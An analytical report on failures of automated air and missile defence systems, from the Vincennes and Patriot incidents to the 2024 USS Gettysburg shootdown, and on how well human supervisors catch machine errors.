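The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, the Stark, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting.

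The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the sensors measured and which buttons the operators pressed. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off, staying inside a civil air corridor and sending only a Mode III code, a kind of IFF reply that both airliners and military aircraft use.

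The mistake began after an operator selected the airliner's track. The selection followed the aircraft automatically, but he had to move by hand the area from which the IFF equipment accepted replies, and he left it over the airport for about 90 seconds. A Mode II reply, which is a military one, then appeared on his display with a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried it as far as the ship. The main computer never linked this reply to the airliner's track, but the operator still announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large tactical display.

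After that, contrary evidence made little impression. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner's pilot didn't answer the ship's warnings on the distress frequencies, but he was busy talking to air traffic controllers and may never have heard them. Once the aircraft was within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending, when it was actually climbing through 11,000 feet. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the read-out in front of him. Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

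Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit the story they expect. The petty officer may also have read out ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and his listeners may have taken them for altitudes.

The Navy's historian offers another explanation in *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018). According to Cox, the ship's computer first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then replaced it with 4131, the number another American ship was using. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 inquiry had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link, but its timeline shows that a crew member called up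 track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the ship fired, when the jet was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, although it was doing about 380. Cox's account is therefore plausible for at least some of the reports, but it does not explain why several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The inquiry traced that figure to the wreckage, which fell past 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

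The inquiry found no negligence, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would face discipline. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were probably not decisive, and he put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been decisive.

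The inquiry judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But a ship set to fire by itself at approaching hostile tracks might still have shot the airliner down, even without a petty officer's mistake. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and standing instructions required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a rule that Crist ordered his staff to correct afterwards.

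The system's design also made the data hard to use under stress. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to read a number on a small display and remember the previous one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, interviewed the former Aegis engineer Matt Jaffe for *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents. Jaffe, who had served on ships in the Vietnam War, urged his employer, RCA, in the 1970s to add an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but the company did not add one. Firing was also awkward, and the tapes show one operator pressing the same request button more than 20 times while his supervisor struggled to complete the authorisation.

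Confidence in Aegis may also have kept a useful warning from reaching the Vincennes. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, watched the same aircraft on a less capable radar and concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information than he did.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. Patriot's success rate in that war is still disputed, but the cause of this failure is well established. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

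After the radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the object should be at the radar's next look. It processes echoes only from a limited area around that point, called the range gate, and an echo inside the gate confirms the track. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time since the last detection.

The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second since it started, and had to convert that number into seconds. One tenth in binary is 0.000110011001100..., which never ends, just as one third is 0.333... in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits, and each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, that error adds up to about 0.34 seconds.

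GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Time since start-up | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as about 1,700 metres a second, which would make the last figure closer to 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud with either figure, because it could no longer track a target once the gate had shifted by half its width. That happened after about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for more than 100.

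The Army already knew about the problem and had corrected the software:

- On 11 February, its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours.
- On 16 February, it released a corrected version of the software.
- On 21 February, it warned users about "very long run times" but did not tell them how long that was.
- On 24 February, the new software reached Saudi Arabia, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).
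- On 26 February, the day after the attack, it reached Dhahran.

Restarting the computer every few hours would have removed the error, and a restart took 60 to 90 seconds. The Army did not tell crews to do this because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. Designers had expected Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf it defended fixed sites. Officials also had enough information to work out the danger, since a shift of 20% in eight hours means 50% in 20 hours, but nobody did this calculation before the attack.

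The warning came from Israel because Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The crew at Dhahran could not have prevented the failure by overruling the computer, because the software was not tracking the Scud and there was no engagement to approve or refuse.

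### Patriot against friendly aircraft in 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. This type of missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so a crew that hesitates may lose its radar and possibly be killed. The crew had about a minute to decide, got no IFF reply from the track, and fired.

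The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software classified the track by its flight profile and missing IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

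Several safeguards that might have corrected the label also failed. The Tornado's IFF probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes it needed to check for a simpler, unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Patriot crew's training emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, and gave little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

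The American investigation was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder and says the crew followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board accepted both points but listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors and judged that the rules were not robust enough. The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will fail in a war with thousands of flights a week, and a defence should not depend on every one working. Ding cites evidence that Patriot had already mistaken aircraft for anti-radiation missiles in operational testing, and that the Army had neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training.

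Within days, another Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on the military's summary. One battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre designated it as one too. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Commanders were by then keeping launchers on standby as a precaution, which gave people a chance to review the decision, but they went ahead because the matching reports had made the crews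 at all three posts more confident.

The second battery's report was strong confirmation only if its errors were independent of the first battery's. The batteries near Karbala may well have shared a source of error. According to Ding, Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false ballistic missile tracks. The military's summary does not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

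Published error rates for the campaign differ because they count different incidents. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts two friendly-fire incidents, or 18% of Patriot's engagements, which implies about 11 in total. Ding adds the F-16 incident and gets three in 12, or 25%. Both rates are alarmingly high, but Patriot engaged so few targets that a single incident changes them greatly. Two shootdowns in the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties of the first 30 days is a rate of about one in 20,000.

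SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also criticised the identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. These problems matter at least as much as autonomy in the F/A-18 case, because people at three posts considered the track and all made the same mistake. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some had lost the skills needed to track all the aircraft around them.

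### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected just before the missile hit, and both airmen survived. The second crew switched on the afterburners and watched the second missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

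The carrier's aircraft had attacked the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy had expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's crew coordinated air defence for the group, but they had not taken part in planning the strikes, and many did not understand when aircraft would leave and return.

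The ship also had poor information about the aircraft around it. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system sometimes displayed old data or failed to match replies to tracks. The crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had a fault. A new shift was taking over in the combat information centre.

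The jets therefore appeared as "unknown". The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and mistook the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. An aircraft returning to a carrier descends towards the ships, as an attacking missile might. It is unclear from public accounts how far Aegis's classification rules contributed to the mistake.

A military lawyer on the strike group's staff was among the first to notice that something was wrong, when friendly tracks appeared where the crew had reported a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first reported engagement. However little time the captain had for the original decision, commanders could have used those minutes to protect the other aircraft.

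The investigators mainly blamed the captain, whom the Navy removed in January 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their finding that his decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy's shortage of refuelling ships had cut an earlier exercise from a planned ten days to two.

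Accounts disagree about the equipment's role. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where crew members did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes the malfunctions in the IFF and the radar. A Navy officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and needed a software fix. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

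The equipment clearly contributed, but its faults were more dangerous because the crew on watch that night did not know about them. When an approaching object does not respond to IFF, that is normally a reason to suspect it, but it means almost nothing if the system is broken. Sailors on the ship had noticed repeated failures during the deployment, but the information did not move up the chain of command.

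### Ding's explanation: how the software was bought

Inquiries look much more closely at crews than at contractors. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA, which developed Aegis. He argues that many accidents begin years before a battle, because the US military has usually bought software by the waterfall method. Under this method, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and the people who will operate it mostly try it out near the end, when major changes are expensive.

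According to Ding, this makes accidents more likely in three ways. Engineers produce confusing displays and controls because they have not watched people use them. They also fail to foresee how crews will use the system, as when the Army left Patriots running for days. Finally, when testers find a fault, it may be too late to redesign the system. The Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed Patriot's identification problems, which had already appeared in training exercises.

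Jaffe's account of Aegis is the best evidence for the first of these claims. He recalls that his team sent the Navy a long specification and that the Navy responded with a single meeting of a few hours. Ding contrasts this with planning software from Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, its engineers fixed an outage within about 12 hours while talking to the people planning the flights.

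The argument fits Aegis better than it fits Dhahran. Ding writes that the correction was not a priority because specialists doubted that anyone ran a Patriot for so long, but GAO attributes the delay to arranging transport in wartime. The Army released a correction within five days of receiving the Israeli data and changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so its process was not very rigid. As Ding says, the developers misunderstood how crews used the system, but they could have found out how by telephoning a few Patriot batteries. A specific warning to restart the system every eight hours would have worked even under the waterfall method.

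Ding's cases also cannot show how much safer another method would be, because he chose three accidents in systems all built by the waterfall method, the military's usual approach. Kessel Run's success came from one 17-day operation, with software that scheduled flights and did not fire weapons. Ding doubts that continuous updating would suit nuclear command and control. His explanation is most convincing as a reason to let experienced crews try a system early, and as a correction to inquiries that consider only the crew's errors.

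### Three failures in 2026

In March 2026, three US F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait, reportedly by a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. On 4 December, another US aircraft shot down a US F-16. If the reports about Kuwait are right, a person in a cockpit fired in both incidents, and no missile defence battery chose the target. Faulty equipment may still have contributed, because fighter pilots also depend on radar, IFF and information from other units. It is too early for firm conclusions, especially about the F-16, but both incidents are reasons not to assume that a human decision for each shot prevents friendly fire.

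During the 2026 war with Iran, a drone that the defences had not detected killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Neither a person nor a computer had a target to judge, so more autonomy in firing would not have helped. Better radar coverage of low, slow aircraft might have helped, as might other sensors that could detect what the radar missed.

### Causes, and the missing count of successes

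The five cases with official inquiries each had several causes:

| Case | Sensors or IFF | Software | Rules | Training | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A stray military IFF reply | Correct data, poorly displayed | Every track from Iran assumed hostile | An inexperienced air-defence coordinator | The crew reported a descent that never happened |
| Dhahran, 1991 | No radar fault found | Clock error that grew with time | No stated limit on running time | No instruction to restart regularly | Officials assumed short running times |
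| Tornado, 2003 | Failed transponder, missing codes | Missile criteria too broad | Self-defence rules too permissive | Emphasis on speed and trust in the system | The crew accepted the missile label |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Possibly false tracks from nearby radars | Possibly failed to reject them | No public finding | Too little attention to aircraft | Three posts reinforced one another's mistake |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty IFF and data link, reduced radar coverage | An IFF fault across the fleet | No public finding | Little practice with the carrier group | The captain fired on poor information |

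In the Vincennes disaster, the computer tracked the airliner correctly, but people misidentified it and fired. As far as anyone has reported, automation did not cause the two friendly-fire incidents of 2026 either. Detection failed at Port Shuaiba. Automated tracking plainly failed at Dhahran, but the decision to fire never arose. The Tornado is the clearest case of an automated classification leading to a false engagement, and the F/A-18 may be another. The Gettysburg case involved both technical and human failures, because faulty systems left the crew short of information and the captain then made a bad decision.

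We cannot tell from these cases whether people or computers make fewer mistakes, because inquiries follow disasters, not the occasions when a crew correctly ignores an airliner or software correctly rejects a false track. Figures from the 2003 campaign supply a small part of the missing information. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it fired at, and batteries held fire against six others because of where they were going to land. The count does not include how often operators stopped a wrong shot or overruled a correct classification.

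There is no public count of correct decisions to compare with the failures, for Patriot, Aegis or any other system described here. Even near misses mostly become known by accident. The 2003 incident in which a Patriot locked on to the F-16 might never have been counted if the pilot had not fired back.

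## Does a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

A supervisor is supposed to stop the shots the software gets wrong. Nobody has published a count of how often supervisors do this in war, so the evidence comes from an Army review of Patriot, interviews with its crews, and experiments in which people identify aircraft with a computer's help. It suggests that supervisors miss many mistakes when they know only what the system shows them, and that they sometimes add mistakes of their own.

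### Why supervising is harder than it sounds

In early 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the US Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports that deployed Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch. Nearly everything they see is harmless, and the software usually handles it correctly, so each quiet shift gives them another reason to think that checking is unnecessary. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

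Operators who have been watching software run an engagement are badly prepared when something abnormal happens. They must first work out what the software is doing and why, whereas operators running the engagement by hand already know what led up to that moment. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people monitoring software notice abnormal events later and take longer to act on them. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to work out what was happening and act.

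The operator also has little to check the machine against. A Patriot crew sits in a van and sees symbols that the software draws from radar and IFF data. If the software mistakes a descending aircraft for a missile, the screen shows a missile. The operator can call up the track's speed and altitude, but these come from the same radar. Information from outside the battery would be more useful, but getting it takes time.

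### What the Army found in its Patriot crews

Vane's question prompted the Army Research Laboratory to review Patriot. Hawley led the review and describes it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). His team spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. Vane suspected a lack of vigilance, poor awareness of what the displays showed, and "unwarranted trust in automation". The team largely agreed, but traced these failings to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

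One of its two main findings was "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators with the rest, mostly watching the software and overriding it when it was wrong. Nobody had asked whether people could do that job well. The other finding was that crews relied too heavily on the automated system. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had become so confident in Patriot that it gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. According to an account that Bode and Watts quote, the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

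Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew can technically stop a shot, but has no grounds for doing so if it does not know when the software is likely to be wrong. Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate. In his view, people are so poor at monitoring for long periods and then suddenly intervening that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

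Hawley's account of the Navy F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003 shows how an extra human step can fail. The launchers were on standby, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire. According to Hawley, the officer who gave the order intended only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten about the automatic mode. The military's published summary, however, describes an order to launch. If Hawley is right, nobody made the final judgement that the standby setting was supposed to allow.

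Hawley knows the system unusually well, but he had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a prediction to defend. His review covered only two shootdowns and included no comparable crews who had avoided one. He acknowledges that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of errors will occur but very weak at predicting how many. His findings explain how supervision broke down, but not how often this happens.

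### Minimal but impossibly complex roles

Bode and Watts argue that the problem extends well beyond Patriot. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four of them in detail. As software took over detection, classification and guidance, operators were left to approve or veto its proposals. To do this properly, they must understand how the software produces those proposals, know its weaknesses, keep track of the surrounding airspace, and decide within seconds whether to trust it. Patriot's air battle software alone has more than 3.5 million lines of code. Bode and Watts describe the operators' roles as "minimal" but "impossibly complex".

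They think this happened gradually. Each upgrade moved one more task to the machine, so no one ever had to decide whether the remaining human role made sense, and armed forces came to regard it as normal. For a human check to be meaningful, they argue, the operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known faults, understand the situation outside, and be able to question the system's conclusion. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that without such conditions the person in the loop may be merely "ornamental". She also notes that automation bias gets worse under pressure and stress, both of which are high for a crew under attack.

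Bode and Watts discuss the case of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. In January 2020, an Iranian crew using a Tor-M1, a short-range air defence system, shot down the airliner after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Commanders had warned the crew to expect cruise missiles. The operator had no picture of the wider air traffic, could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts point out that the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software was unlikely to have confused them. The disaster is therefore good evidence of how people decide without time or information, but it is probably not an example of a supervisor missing a machine's mistake.

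Their argument is strongest for engagements that last seconds. It is weaker for the US ground-based midcourse system, whose crews may have several minutes. "Impossibly" is also too strong for a well-informed Patriot crew tracking one slow aircraft. They also cannot say how often operators succeed, because they studied failures in detail.

### What Patriot crews think goes wrong

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for an Army research institute. They asked each person to rank eight problems by how badly they could damage a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9, followed by trouble putting critical information together, at 5.6. Automation bias ranked second to last, at 3.0.

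This seems to contradict Hawley, but the interviews suggest an explanation. Many soldiers said their training had stressed the consequences of blind trust so heavily that they would never simply defer to the machine when deciding whether to fire. More experienced soldiers replied that operators could still rely on it too much in other ways. For example, an operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar may accept a wrong track without feeling that he has trusted the system too much. On this view, automation bias results from poor understanding of the system.

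The warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than the other groups, although the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. The low average is also weak reassurance, because people who trust a machine too much are unlikely to notice that they do. The researchers did not measure anyone's performance, so the interviews are better evidence of where crews feel unprepared than of how often they make mistakes.

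### Experiments with AI advice

Two experiments measured what people do when a computer advises them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. Each then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

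People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The differences are fairly small, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Accepting advice may therefore have been sensible. The result is a reason not to assume that a brief introduction to AI will make soldiers more careful, but it does not measure how trained crews behave.

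For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
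| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake on the AI's advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The researchers suggest that West Point's training may be responsible but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were all volunteers from one university, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

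Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a far more common error than trust. This figure may be too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes leaving these out. With 236 cadets, five easier aircraft each, and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis contains 516. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the real rate of distrust could be much lower.

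Neither experiment closely resembled the work of a Patriot crew. The participants worked alone for a few minutes, with nothing at stake, and the advice was wrong about half the time. A real classifier is wrong far less often, which probably makes its errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. The experiments tested only whether people follow bad advice. They did not test whether a supervisor notices an attack that the machine has missed, and such an attack can get through the defence.

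### When a veto makes things worse

Montgomery argues that US policy overestimates how much time people will have to make a judgement and how good that judgement will be. Her study opens with an imaginary attack in the South China Sea. An American destroyer has set Aegis to wait for an operator's permission, as ships normally do in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit it before its interceptors can stop them. The scenario doesn't show how often this would happen, but the danger is real for the fastest attacks.

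Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts part of this argument. He thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation, and a crew that trusts the software too little can interfere with it too much. Crews can also reject correct information, and Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes, where they say Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Their account overstates what Aegis could do, but the crew's reports were wrong on points where Aegis's data were correct.

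A supervisor's veto reduces the total number of errors only if it stops more wrong shots than right ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system proposes to shoot at 100 tracks, 90 of them attackers and 10 friendly. Without a supervisor, it makes 10 errors. A hurried supervisor stops 5 of the wrong shots but also 9 of the right ones, which raises the total to 14. A supervisor with a list of returning aircraft and an extra minute stops 8 wrong shots and only 1 right one, which lowers the total to 3.

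More generally, let *p* be the chance that a track the system selects to shoot is hostile, and let *F* and *L* again be the harms of a false engagement and a leak. If the supervisor stops a share *s* of wrong shots and a share *v* of right ones, the veto reduces harm only when (1 − *p*)*sF* is greater than *pvL*. In the example, the well-informed supervisor helps if the two errors are equally harmful. If a leak is ten times as harmful as a false engagement, even that supervisor does more harm than good.

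A supervisor who has only the information the software has already used can only stop shots more or less at random, so *s* and *v* are equal. The veto then helps only if *p* is below *F*/(*F* + *L*), in which case the system should not have been firing at such tracks anyway. Changing its threshold would work better than asking someone to guess. A human check can improve the result only if the person has information or time that the machine lacks. The information might be a flight plan, a phone call from another unit, or the knowledge that the radar has been producing false tracks all week.

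### Which remedies help

Training can supply some of that information if it teaches crews how the system fails. The Army's inquiry after 2003 criticised Patriot training for rote drills, and Hawley's team built an alternative in which expert operators coached soldiers through difficult cases. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that a trial with soldiers from an operational unit went well. Units could then buy the extra equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. It also kept moving soldiers to new jobs before they had the several years needed to become experts.

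By 2017 the Army was teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching crews why the system behaves as it does, and grading their judgement as well as whether they hit the target. But vigilance is hard to train outside a deployment, because few exercises include a 12-hour wait. Bode and Watts regard rigorous training as necessary but "not a panacea", and the Patriot record supports this view.

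Showing uncertainty is promising for people who know how to use it. The cadets relied on an adviser about half as much when told that it was still in testing, but the label made little difference to comparable members of the public. However, the label described the adviser in general, and the advice was equally likely to be wrong with either label. A crew needs warnings that bear on the particular track, for example that it only just met the criteria for a missile, or that IFF has failed to recognise several friendly aircraft that day. The second warning would have been useful to the crew of the USS Gettysburg. Software may also give a high confidence score to an object it has misidentified. Crews may stop paying attention to frequent warnings, and Drzymala and colleagues describe operators who turn off or ignore alerts.

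An independent second sensor addresses the problem more directly. Bode and Watts want operators to have sources besides the system's own output to check its recommendations against. The second sensor must be able to give a different reading from the first. Another Patriot radar nearby may have the same fault, as may have happened with the F/A-18, while a camera or an aircraft's radar would probably fail for different reasons. If software can combine data from the two sensors reliably, it should do so without waiting for a person. A human supervisor is more useful when the second source provides information the software cannot process, such as a pilot's voice on the radio.

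Slower modes give operators more time to decide when the threat is low. After 2003, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which makes Patriot wait for an operator's explicit consent before firing. It replaced the improvised standby arrangement and made it much clearer which action would fire a missile. During the war, the Air Force had already gone further and taken away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission from a higher headquarters. Luckily, no more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

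When a system has several modes, crews can also forget which one it is in. The officer in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 apparently did, and some of the soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed thought this confusion could lead to friendly fire. The current mode should therefore be impossible to overlook, and changing it should require a deliberate act. Commanders need a rule for leaving the slow mode before an attack arrives, because without one Montgomery's example of the destroyer becomes realistic.

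Automatic holds would depend less on human attention. The software would not fire at objects in airliner corridors or on the return routes of friendly aircraft unless a commander had lifted the hold. Patriot already uses an aircraft's compliance with the airspace plan to help classify its track, but a hold would block the shot itself. The evidence for holds comes from accidents rather than experiments. Iran Air 655 and Flight 752 were both in civil corridors, and a hold might have saved them if it had also applied to shots that a person ordered. It would not protect an aircraft that had strayed off its route or whose route nobody had entered. An enemy who learned the routes could also send missiles along them, so the hold would need an exception for objects flying faster than any aircraft can.

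## What would launch platforms on the seabed change?

Patriot, Aegis and the ground-based midcourse system all have crews who can talk to their superiors and notice when equipment malfunctions. A launcher on the seabed would have no crew, and seawater would block most radio signals to it. Its owners would have to make in advance many of the decisions that crews now make during an attack.

The proposals cover both offensive nuclear missiles and interceptors. An offensive missile would lie hidden so that an enemy could not destroy it in a first strike, and it could wait hours for the order to retaliate, but an interceptor would have to leave the water within seconds of a warning. Engineers have launched models of the offensive weapon, but no country has fielded a seabed interceptor.

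### Orca, a missile in a capsule

In the early 1960s, the US company General Dynamics used its own money to design Orca, a capsule that would lie on the seabed with a ballistic missile inside. On receiving a sonar signal, the capsule would rise to the surface and launch the missile. The company built and successfully launched a quarter-scale version, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia May Have Revived the Idea of a Seabed Ballistic Missile Launcher* (2026). The article puts the cost at about a tenth of that of a submarine-launched missile, including long-term operating expenses, mostly because Orca needed no submarine or crew. An enemy might find a few capsules, but the owner could tolerate losing some.

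The tests showed that a small capsule could surface and launch, but the cost estimate depended on a full-sized one still working after years under water, which the tests could not show. The US Navy chose submarines instead and spent about $125 billion, in today's money, on 41 of them and their missiles.

Orca came up again in a 1980 Pentagon study. According to Fakti's *The secret Russian project Scythia* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on German reporting, the study found that its advantages were durability, low cost and little risk of destruction by an enemy. But it was hard to send data to the missiles, or even to check that they worked, without revealing where they were. The United States apparently dropped the idea for these reasons.

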